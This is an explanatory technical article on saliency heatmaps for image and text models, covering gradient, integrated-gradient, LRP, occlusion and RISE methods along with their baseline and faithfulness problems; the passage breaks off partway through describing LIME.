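# Heatmaps and other visual explanations of image and text models

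## What a visual explanation shows and what it assumes

A visual explanation of a neural network is a picture meant to show why the network produced a particular output. The most common kind is the heatmap, which overlays colour on a photograph or text, strongest on the pixels or words that mattered most to the output according to some method of measuring importance. Many papers call it a saliency map. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) report in *Saliency Cards* that machine-learning researchers use heatmaps to evaluate new models and clinicians use them in decisions about patients. Heatmaps began with image classifiers and have since spread to text classifiers, language models and models that take images and text together.

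An image classifier picks one label from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn with a ball beside it, the classifier might pick "dog". The heatmap for that label might be red over the dog's face, yellow over its chest and blank over the grass. Similarly, a text classifier might label this film review "positive": "The first half drags, but the acting is superb and I cried at the end." Its heatmap might be dark green on "superb", pale green on "cried" and blank on "drags".

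The colours alone do not support the conclusions most viewers will draw: that the image network found the dog and recognised it by its face, and that the text network weighed a slow first half against fine acting and decided in favour. Technical literature can also read too much into heatmaps. The survey *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) says that a heatmap lets users "easily understand" why a model decides as it does, because they can examine the most salient parts.

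### From pixels and words to one number

A network receives a photograph as numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* took images of 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers. It returned 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in ImageNet, the photograph collection they had trained it on.

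Zeiler and Fergus used a convolutional network. Its first layer has 96 filters, each a 7-by-7 grid of learned weights. The network slides a filter across the image two pixels at a time, multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums form a feature map, a grid that records where in the image the pattern occurs. The network then sets negative values to zero and keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which leaves 96 feature maps of 55 by 55 cells. Later layers apply their own filters to the maps from the layer before and detect more complex patterns. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and colour edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole keyboards and dogs in the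 fifth. The last layers no longer keep the grid layout and combine all the values into one score per class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A heatmap explains only one of a model's outputs, called the target output, and the choice of target matters. The probability of "dog" rises when the score for "dog" rises, but also when the scores for "cat" and "fox" fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) for using the raw score to generate pictures of a class. They also computed their heatmaps from the raw score.

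Many heatmaps start from a gradient, which measures how fast the target output changes when an input value changes very slightly. If raising one pixel's value by 0.01 raises the "dog" score by 0.03, the gradient at that pixel is about 3. Backpropagation, the backward pass through the network that training also uses, computes the gradients for all pixels at once. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large gradient to mean that a small change to that pixel would affect the score a lot.

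An image model takes in pixels, but a text model first splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) used embeddings of 60 numbers for one of its tasks and drew a coloured cell for every number. Few readers can interpret 60 cells per word. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) shows film reviews from the website IMDB in a simpler, now familiar form, with one score per word.

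Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer updates a token's list of numbers with information from other tokens, and the attention weights determine what share comes from each. A text classifier built this way outputs one score for "positive" and another for "negative". A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, selects one, appends it to the text and computes again, as Vo (2026) explains in the primer *From Pixels to Prompts*. The target output for a language model is therefore usually the probability of a single next token.

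Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied the same design to photographs in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They cut the image into square patches, convert the pixel values of each patch into an embedding, add numbers that mark its position, and feed the sequence to a transformer as if the patches were words. With patches 16 pixels wide, an image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 tokens.

Models that take both images and text join a visual encoder of this sort to a language model. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages them down to 256 visual tokens before passing them to the language model. A heatmap with one score per visual token therefore has only 16 by 16 cells, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. Any smoothness on screen comes from how the heatmap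 is drawn.

### Heatmaps and their lookalikes

A heatmap is specific to one input and one target output, so explaining "ball" instead of "dog" in the same photograph requires a new map. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers have never agreed on which question the maps are for. Even for the same animal, "why husky?", "why dog?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" need different maps. Fur texture, for example, may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu without distinguishing a dog from a cat. Without a caption, a viewer can't tell which of these questions a heatmap is meant to answer.

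Feature visualisation, unlike a heatmap method, produces an artificial image that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. The usual procedure starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation. The result concerns the network in general rather than any particular photograph. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, makes this distinction and acknowledges that the terminology is messy, since some researchers had used "feature visualization" for heatmap methods. Simonyan and colleagues presented both kinds of picture in one paper, an artificial image for a whole class and a heatmap for a given photograph. Zeiler and Fergus did something in between, taking real photographs that strongly activated a feature map and reconstructing the pattern responsible.

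Attention weights can be displayed as lines between words or as shading over words and patches. The shading can look like a heatmap, but an attention weight describes how one layer mixes information between tokens, and drawing it doesn't require choosing a target output. The raw weights for the dog photograph are the same whether one asks about "dog" or "ball". Hou and Castanon (2023), in *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, treat attention displays as a separate category that arrived with language models, and list several papers that dispute or defend their value as explanations.

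The term "saliency map" predates visual explanations of models and first meant a map of what catches the eye. Itti and Koch (2001) trace it to a 1985 model by Koch and Ullman, in which the map recorded how conspicuous each location in a scene was. *A model of saliency-based visual attention for rapid scene analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) turned the idea into a working system modelled on the early visual system of primates. The system combined image features at several scales into one map, then selected locations in order of decreasing saliency. Current research uses neural networks to predict such maps. A red ball on a green lawn would probably score high on such a map, though it may contribute nothing to a model's answer "dog".

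Researchers can check the older maps against human gaze. They record where several observers fix their eyes and pool the results into a density map, as *A Compact Deep Architecture for Real-time Saliency Prediction* (2020) describes. There is no equivalent measurement for a classifier, so researchers can't check its heatmaps the same way. A map of human gaze over the dog photograph wouldn't show whether the heatmap is correct either, because the network may depend on something that people ignore.

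### From photographs to text, and to both

Zeiler and Fergus published their work within weeks of Simonyan and colleagues in late 2013. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a classifier identifies the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings, so they slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball", because there was one in the picture. Simonyan and colleagues used gradients instead, which took only one backward pass. They credited a 2010 paper with a similar technique for another kind of classifier.

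Li, Chen and colleagues applied the gradient method to text in a 2015 preprint, published in 2016. For the sentence "I hate the movie", the scores in all three of their networks were high for "hate" and low for the other words. The method is harder to apply to text than this example suggests. Relevant pixels tend to lie together, as Hou and Castanon point out, while the words that matter in a film review may be far apart. In a transformer, the numbers at each position after the first layer also depend on the entire input, so a score for position five is no longer simply a score for the fifth word.

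A classifier gives one answer per image, but models that read both images and text write a sentence, in which each word is a separate output that can have its own heatmap. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method designed for this situation, in which the words already written interfere with the map for the next one. *Understanding How MLLMs Describe Artworks Using Token Activation Maps* (2026) applies the method to descriptions of art. A word may also depend little on the image. After "a man walking his", the word "dog" is a good guess even without the photograph, so the method in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) estimates how much a word depends on the image and how much on the model's expectations about language.

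### The argument behind every heatmap

Whatever the input, a heatmap explains something only if an argument of this form holds:

1. The importance scores reflect what the model used.
2. The colours reflect the scores.
3. The viewer reads the colours correctly.

Therefore the viewer learns why the model answered as it did.

Several research groups have made a similar division. Boggust and colleagues sort the properties of heatmap methods by how the method computes its scores, how the scores respond to the model and the data, and how people perceive the result. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) distinguish an explanation's content, its visual encoding and its perception. They criticize most studies of people using heatmaps for holding the encoding fixed. The division is useful because any one of the premises can fail while the other two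 hold.

Suppose the classifier answered "dog" because of the lawn, having learned from training photographs in which dogs mostly stood on grass. A method whose scores follow sharp outlines would still put red on the dog's face. Even if the colours matched the scores exactly, a careful viewer would come away with a false belief about the model. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it correctly describes what the output depends on, and plausible when it matches what people expect. This one would be plausible but unfaithful, and the viewer could not tell that from the picture alone. What counts as "used" also depends on how the method tests the model. Changing a pixel slightly and removing a whole region are different interventions, and they can produce different scores for the same photograph even when both calculations are correct.

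Correct scores can still produce misleading colours. To draw a heatmap, software scales the scores and assigns them colours. If it stretches every map to the full range of colours, a map of tiny scores has the same bright red as a map of huge ones. If it drops negative scores, a word that may have counted against the answer "positive", such as "drags" in the film review, looks the same as a word that made no difference. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) says a low score can mean that the input carries less information for the answer, none, or information against it, and concludes that readers would always need reference points.

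Interpreting a heatmap takes more than noticing the coloured area. *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps using a heatmap for a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish. The viewer notices a red area in the middle, uses knowledge of heatmaps to understand what red stands for, and then needs knowledge of the model, the data and the method to draw a conclusion about the model. Zhao and colleagues describe a shortcut that people may take. They compare the coloured area with the object they recognise, such as a beagle, and if the two overlap well, they assume that the model answered "beagle", when it may have answered "grass".

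Viewers of highlighted text also tend to supply a human motive for the highlighting. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this social attribution in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, and show that it can go wrong even when the highlighting is accurate. They consider systems in which one component selects words from a film review and a second classifies the review from those words alone. The highlighting therefore shows exactly which words the second component received. But the selection could work as a code, with commas among the selected words for one class and full stops for the other, while the reader assumes the words were chosen because they express a judgement about the film.

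Even a faithful, well-drawn and correctly read heatmap shows only which part of an image a network relied on, not how the network got from that part to the label "dog". *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a Siberian husky and two heatmaps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", which look essentially the same.

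## Gradient scores: sensitivity and contribution

A pixel can be important to a "dog" score in two senses. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if the pixel changed slightly, while contribution is how much of the score is due to the pixel. Researchers have built gradient methods for both and often print the resulting maps side by side, although the two can differ completely.

If a model's score is 3a + 0.5b, the score is six times as sensitive to a as to b. But for an input with a = 0.1 and b = 4, a contributes only 0.3 to the score, while b contributes 2. Both rankings are correct. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, note that people who debug linear models regularly inspect the contributions, which are the products of coefficient and input value. Even in this linear model, b's contribution depends on a comparison, because 2 is how much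 b adds to the score compared with b = 0.

### The plain gradient and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient measures sensitivity. If S_c(x) is the network's score for class c on image x, the map is

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x) / ∂x

Backpropagation gives each pixel three derivatives, one per colour, which one can merge by adding their absolute values. This discards the sign, which often does little harm in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out that the gradient would be negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark background, even though both images show a ball.

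Plain gradient maps are usually noisy, with bright pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that these scattered pixels might truly matter to the network, but guessed that the derivatives fluctuate sharply with tiny changes to the image. To illustrate this, they gradually added a small random perturbation to one image and tracked the derivatives for one of its pixels. The derivatives changed a great deal, even though the first and last images looked the same to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly.

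SmoothGrad therefore averages the map over many slightly altered copies of the image:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ M_c(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random noise drawn independently from a normal distribution. Smilkov and colleagues got good results with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They inspected 200 randomly chosen images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. The score still measures sensitivity, but over a small neighbourhood instead of at a single point.

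Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise reflects the model or the limits of the method. The definition of the map answers part of this question, since the map is meant to show the model's derivatives and a speckled map shows them correctly. But it is doubtful how useful a derivative is if it varies with changes to the image too small to see.

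### When the gradient is zero and the contribution is not

Averaging over a neighbourhood doesn't help when the whole neighbourhood is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For x below 1, the formula reduces to f(x) = x, which has slope 1. From x = 1 onwards, the output stays at 1 and the slope is 0. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, so a gradient heatmap would leave the only input blank, even though increasing x from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

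The outputs of large networks also flatten, an effect known as saturation. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a plainer account of the same research, describes a photograph of a fireboat that a classifier labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. The researchers dimmed the photograph in steps until it was black. The probability hardly changed above about a fifth of full brightness. The gradient at full brightness was therefore measured where the output was flat, and its map highlighted pixels below a bridge that seemed unrelated to the boat.

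That map already included a common correction, gradient times input, which multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value:

xᵢ × ∂F(x) / ∂xᵢ

F is the target output. In a linear model, this product equals the contribution. For the fireboat, however, the products for all pixels added up to 0.000046, which leaves nearly all of the probability unexplained. The multiplication makes maps look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, because a black-and-white edge there can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none.

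Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, gathers the slope along the whole way instead of only at the end. The user picks a baseline x′, such as a black image. Software then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, computes the gradient at many points on the way, averages these gradients, and multiplies the average for each pixel by the distance that pixel has travelled:

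IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the one-input example, with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the path runs through the points 2α. The slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance from the baseline, 2, gives an integrated gradient of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

| Score for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | At x = 0.5 | At x = 2 |
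|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradient, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The match with the rise in output is no accident. Integrated gradients always satisfies a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change in height. Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, and completeness provides a way to check that sum. In the example, 10 evenly spaced points give 0.8 and 100 points give 0.98, if the slope at the corner is counted as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5 per cent, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise comparing the sum with the difference in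 output and adding points if the two don't match.

Because the scores add up to a known total, their size and sign have a meaning that plain gradients lack, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) also points out. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 per cent of the score and all other pairs for −3 per cent.

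Methods that satisfy completeness can still divide the total differently. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is 0 for both, and the first input is 1 and the second is 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight path. Shapley values, which average over the orders in which inputs can switch from baseline to real value, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", but they prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play the same role and have the same values.

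### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, aims at contribution by another route. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define it by a conservation rule. The method treats the output score as a quantity of "relevance" and hands it down from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels, and the total must stay the same throughout:

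f(x) = … = Σ R(layer l + 1) = Σ R(layer l) = … = Σ R(pixels)

Many ways of sharing out relevance would satisfy this. The basic one divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons below in proportion to what each of them fed into it:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the activation of the lower neuron i times the weight that connects it to the upper neuron j. Suppose a neuron received 6 from one input and −1 from another, and holds relevance 5. It passes 6 back to the first input and −1 to the second. A negative share counts against the class. *What is relevant in a text document?* uses LRP this way to mark words as evidence for or against a label.

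The scores depend on how the network is built, even where that makes no difference to its output. Sundararajan and colleagues compare these two networks:

A: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

A and B give the same output for every input. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both give 1. In A, the last neuron receives 3 from the first branch and −1 from the second. The rule splits the neuron's relevance of 1 in that ratio, giving 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂, and the constant −1 gets no share. In B, the last neuron receives 2 and −1, so the inputs get 2 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

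Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw in LRP, since training could arrive at either network by chance. The objection is strong if a heatmap is meant to show what the output depends on. Someone who wants to know how the network computes its answer may prefer a method that distinguishes A from B, although they can learn very little about the computation from colours on pixels.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that a common variant of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks without constant terms, although the two methods' formulas look different.

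### Scores for words

In a text model, backpropagation returns one derivative for each number in a token's embedding. To colour a whole word, a heatmap method has to combine these derivatives into a single score, and whether that score has a sign depends on how it combines them.

Imagine a word with an embedding of only two numbers, (2, 1), and a gradient of (3, −4). There are at least three ways to get a single score:

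- The norm of the gradient is √(3² + 4²) = 5. It measures how strongly the output reacts to a small shift of the embedding in the most effective direction. It can never be negative, so "superb" and "drags" in the film review could get the same colour.
- Gradient times input, added up over the embedding, is 3 × 2 + (−4) × 1 = 2. This score has a sign, and it estimates what the word adds compared with an embedding of zeros.
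- The sum of the derivatives alone is 3 − 4 = −1. It has a sign too, but it describes the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which corresponds to no change of wording.

So one word can score 5, 2 or −1 from the same gradient. Integrated gradients works like the second option. It scores each number in the embedding and adds those scores to get the word's score. Adding them preserves completeness, meaning that the word scores still add up to the difference in output. Taking a norm instead would not preserve this property.

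Saturation also affects text heatmaps. According to *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for the open-source Learning Interpretability Tool, a token with a gradient of zero may be irrelevant or saturated, and there is no simple way to tell which. The tutorial also shows a film review for which gradient times input gave scores with the opposite sign from those of the other methods.

Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of zeros as the empty word. No word has that embedding, so the network never receives it as input in ordinary use. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes zero the limiting case of an unimportant word. For the translation system, they set the embedding of every token to zero except the markers for the start and end of the sentence. Another candidate is the token that many models use to fill unused space. The network was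 trained on inputs containing this token, but it may have learned to associate the token with something, such as the end of the text.

### The trouble with black

With a black baseline, which seems the natural choice for images, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of zero, however much the network depends on that pixel. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline, which is zero at those pixels. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show this on a photograph of a killer whale, whose black parts stay unmarked. They also give the example of a model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient has a reading of 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of 0 gives that reading a score of zero, however much it contributes to the model's prediction of danger.

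Any single colour has this blind spot, so Sturmfels and colleagues go through the alternatives:

- The image farthest from the original in pixel values. This has no blind spot, but the outlines of the original remain visible in it, so it is hardly empty.
- A blurred copy. Blurring looks like missing information to a person, but a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes and so gets little credit.
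- Random noise. Some noise pixels will match the image by chance, and averaging over many noise images reduces the problem.
- Photographs from the training set, again averaged over many. This is called expected gradients, and it needs more computation to settle.

They do not conclude that any one option is best. In *Attribution in Scale and Space*, Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020) object to noise baselines for another reason. As the noise is gradually turned into the image, shapes can appear that belong to neither, and the map may then mark features that aren't in the image. They believe this happened with a photograph of a starfish. Their method follows a path of decreasing blur and needs no separate baseline. They tested it on a carton that a network had correctly classified as "eggnog". Their method highlighted the packaging label, while integrated gradients with a noise baseline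 highlighted the top of the carton. When they gave the network similar containers without the label, it classified them as "water jug". This is good evidence for their map of that one carton.

Most of these baselines look empty to a person. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) argues that emptiness should be judged by the model's output, and searches for the input that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible. This could matter for a network that sorts black images from white ones, because a black image clearly belongs to one of its two classes.

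### Same predictions, different maps

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, built an experiment around the special role of zero. They trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black, with black stored as 0 and white as 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, so that black became −1 and white became 0. They didn't retrain anything. A neuron in the first layer computes w·x + b, where w holds its weights and b is a constant. If the input becomes x + m, replacing b with b − w·m cancels the shift:

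w·(x + m) + (b − w·m) = w·x + b

From there on the two networks have the same weights, give the same output for each digit, and are both right 98.3 per cent of the time. Their gradients are also identical, so their plain gradient maps were too. Gradient times input gave different maps, because multiplying by the input blanks out the black background in the first network and the white strokes of the digit in the second. LRP also gave different maps, as did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. When the baseline was set to the darkest value in the data, which moves with the shift, integrated gradients gave the same map for both networks. SmoothGrad gave the same map for both only when the method it was averaging did.

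Kindermans and colleagues then chose a shift m that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat on one particular digit, working backwards from the desired map. They limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel to keep the digit visible, and again adjusted the constants so that the predictions stayed the same. A cat appeared in the maps from gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it derives its reference point from how the data vary, which adding a constant doesn't change.

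Tan replies that the test is unfair to the baseline of zeros because it shifts the input and changes the network but leaves the baseline the same. Zero means black for the first network and white for the second, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other compares it with a white one. When Tan shifted the baseline as well, the two maps agreed. Tan reports that they still differed for a cross-shaped shift, but this seems to conflict with the algebra. If the second network fully cancels the shift, then moving the baseline by the same amount reproduces every point on the path and every gradient, whatever the shift looks like, so the cat would disappear too.

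*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) sets out the more general defence behind this, for Shapley values. (Taly is also one of the inventors of integrated gradients.) An explanation contrasts the input with some reference, so choosing the reference means choosing the question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews social science research according to which people's why-questions have the same form, "why this rather than that?" On this view, it isn't a flaw that different baselines give different maps, because each baseline sets a different question. With a black baseline, the question is why the network outputs "killer whale" for this photograph rather than for a black frame, and the whale's black skin is not part of the difference between the two.

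A case in the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial fits this view, although the tutorial doesn't present it that way. A classifier had labelled a film review negative, and integrated gradients gave "actress" and "her" clearly positive scores for that label, which looked like a possible sign of sexism. Changing the words to "actor" and "his" barely moved the prediction, its confidence or the scores. So "actress" contributed something compared with an embedding of zeros, but almost nothing compared with "actor". The second comparison is the relevant one for detecting sexism, and the default heatmap doesn't show it.

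The defence is sound but limited. Users need to know what zero represents in their data, which changes with common preparation steps such as subtracting the average colour. They also need to want the comparison that their baseline provides, and few people want a photograph explained by comparison with a black image. The defence works better for integrated gradients, where users can choose the baseline, than for gradient times input and basic LRP, where it is fixed at zero. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions and that researchers should report their assumptions along with the heatmap.

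### Training networks for cleaner maps

Another approach is to change the network instead of the explanation method. Smilkov and colleagues noticed that adding noise to the training images makes gradient maps sharper. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) uses a stronger version of this idea, adversarial training. For each training image, the procedure searches within a small limit for the change that most worsens the network's performance, then trains the network on the altered image. The network learns to give steady answers near each example. The paper compares ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an added component that blurs the feature maps after the first block of layers. It tests them on images of clothing (FMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and a ten-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNette).

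Adversarial training concentrated the scores on fewer pixels. An index of concentration for plain gradient maps rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on ImageNette. The maps also changed less when the researchers added noise to the input. However, they became less stable relative to the network's output scores, sometimes changing noticeably when those scores hardly changed. The blur partly reversed this loss of stability.

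Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNette images from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent, and adding the blur lowered it further to 66.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary images fell from 90.9 to about 80 per cent both with and without the blur, while accuracy on deliberately altered images rose from 4.8 to about 54 per cent.

Bhusal and colleagues then showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each student saw maps for 20 images from FMNIST and CIFAR-10, made from models trained in all three ways, and rated two statements from 1 to 5. The students didn't know which kind of training each map came from.

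| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with blur | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The preference is clear, but even the best maps scored only a little above the middle of the scale. One student praised the blurred version because it "better matches the object", which is a judgement of plausibility. The trust ratings are more worrying, because the networks rated most trustworthy make about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images from these two collections as those rated least trustworthy.

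The three maps in each comparison describe three different networks, and a plain gradient map gives the correct derivatives for each, so a cleaner one is no more accurate. A clean map of the retrained network also gives no new information about the original. However, the speckle shrank while the method stayed the same, which suggests that some of it comes from the network. Bhusal and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing high-scoring pixels and measuring how far performance fell. On ImageNette, the result for plain gradients rose from 0.13 to 0.19 with the full treatment, but on FMNIST the result for integrated gradients dropped from 0.32 to 0.28. These figures are weak evidence either way because they depend on both the quality of the map and the fragility of the network.

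Sturmfels and colleagues show a case where the tidier map is certainly wrong. They altered the MNIST digits so that the brightness of a patch in the top left corner indicated the correct label, and trained a network on them that reached over 99 per cent accuracy. An edge detector followed by a blur, which doesn't use the network, drew a neat outline of each digit, while expected gradients marked the corner. The researchers confirmed that the network relied heavily on the patch by removing it from the test images.

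## Hiding parts of the input and watching the output

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change. Someone who wonders why a network answered "dog" usually has a larger change in mind: what would the answer have been without the dog? Removal methods hide part of the input, run the model again and record how the target output changes. The simplest removal score for part i of an input x is

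score(i) = F(x) − F(x without i)

The effect of removing part of the input can differ completely from the output's sensitivity to small changes in that part. Where the output has saturated, the gradient is zero, but removing the part can still change the output a lot. Conversely, an almost black pixel can have a steep gradient even though making it fully black barely changes the output.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) show in *Explaining by Removing* that 26 explanation methods work by removing parts of the input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which output they track, and how they turn the results into one score per part. Covert and colleagues connect the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two situations that differ in a single circumstance. Most of these methods need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work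 on models whose internals are secret. The drawback is computing time, because every altered input requires another run of the model.

### A sliding square

The simplest removal method is Zeiler and Fergus's sliding grey square, which later papers call occlusion. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) used a square 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. An image of 224 by 224 pixels then takes 441 runs of the model, one for each of the 21 positions across and 21 down.

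Zeiler and Fergus also compared the results with the network's internal activations. In a photograph of a car, the feature map with the strongest activation in the last convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. So a feature can activate strongly without having much influence on the network's answer.

The result depends on the size of the square. A small square may cover a dog's eye but leave enough of the dog visible for the model to recognise it, while a large one may cover both the dog and the ball. It is a worse problem when the image contains the same evidence twice, because the model can still use one copy when the other is covered.

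Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 when at least one is visible and 0.1 when neither is. Covering either dog alone changes nothing, so the occlusion map is blank over both. The same can happen with the review "A superb cast and a brilliant script". Removing either "superb" or "brilliant" leaves the classifier with the other, so both words score zero. Each of these measurements is correct, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the dogs and the words of praise don't matter. Hiding both dogs or both words at once would show that they do, and the next three methods all hide several parts at a time.

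### RISE: averaging over random masks

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, hides about half of the image at random, thousands of times. A pixel's score is the average output over the masks that leave it visible:

S(pixel) ≈ (1 / (N × E[M])) × Σᵢ F(x ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel)

Here x ⊙ Mᵢ is the image darkened by mask i, and Mᵢ(pixel) is 1 if the mask shows the pixel and 0 if it hides the pixel. N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average mask value.

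Petsiuk and colleagues mask patches of the image instead of single pixels, because single pixels allow far too many combinations and scattered changes to them can distort a network's output. To make each mask, they set each cell of a 7 by 7 grid to 1 or 0 with equal chance, then smoothly enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels, which gives the mask soft edges. They then crop a 224 by 224 area at a random offset, so that the cell borders fall in different places each time. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and the maps were still sometimes noisy.

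In the two-dog photograph, suppose each mask shows or hides each dog completely. The output is 0.9 whenever the left dog is visible, so the left dog scores 0.9, and the right dog does too for the same reason. A piece of lawn scores 0.7, the average output over the four combinations of visible and hidden dogs. RISE therefore marks both dogs, but since the lawn scores 0.7 without contributing to the output, only the differences between scores within a RISE map are meaningful.

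The method can explain odd mistakes. One network detected a cow in a photograph of several sheep, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few black sheep. They also applied RISE to a captioning model, using the probability of the next word as the target output, and got separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" from one street scene.

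### LIME: superpixels and a linear model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). When the input is an image, LIME first divides it into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Quickshift is one algorithm for this step (*GLIME*, 2023). The dog photograph might break up into an ear, a muzzle, the ball and several pieces of lawn.

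Ribeiro and colleagues group pixels into patches mainly so that people can understand the explanation. They argue that nobody can be expected to understand an answer when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is shown. A few recognisable patches are easier to take in. Grouping also means fewer runs of the model, and it makes each removal large enough to affect the output, which hiding a single pixel rarely does. In text, words already serve as convenient units.

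LIME then works as follows:

1. Make many versions of the input, each with a random selection of parts hidden. Write each version as a list z′ of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden).
2. Run the model on every version z to get F(z).
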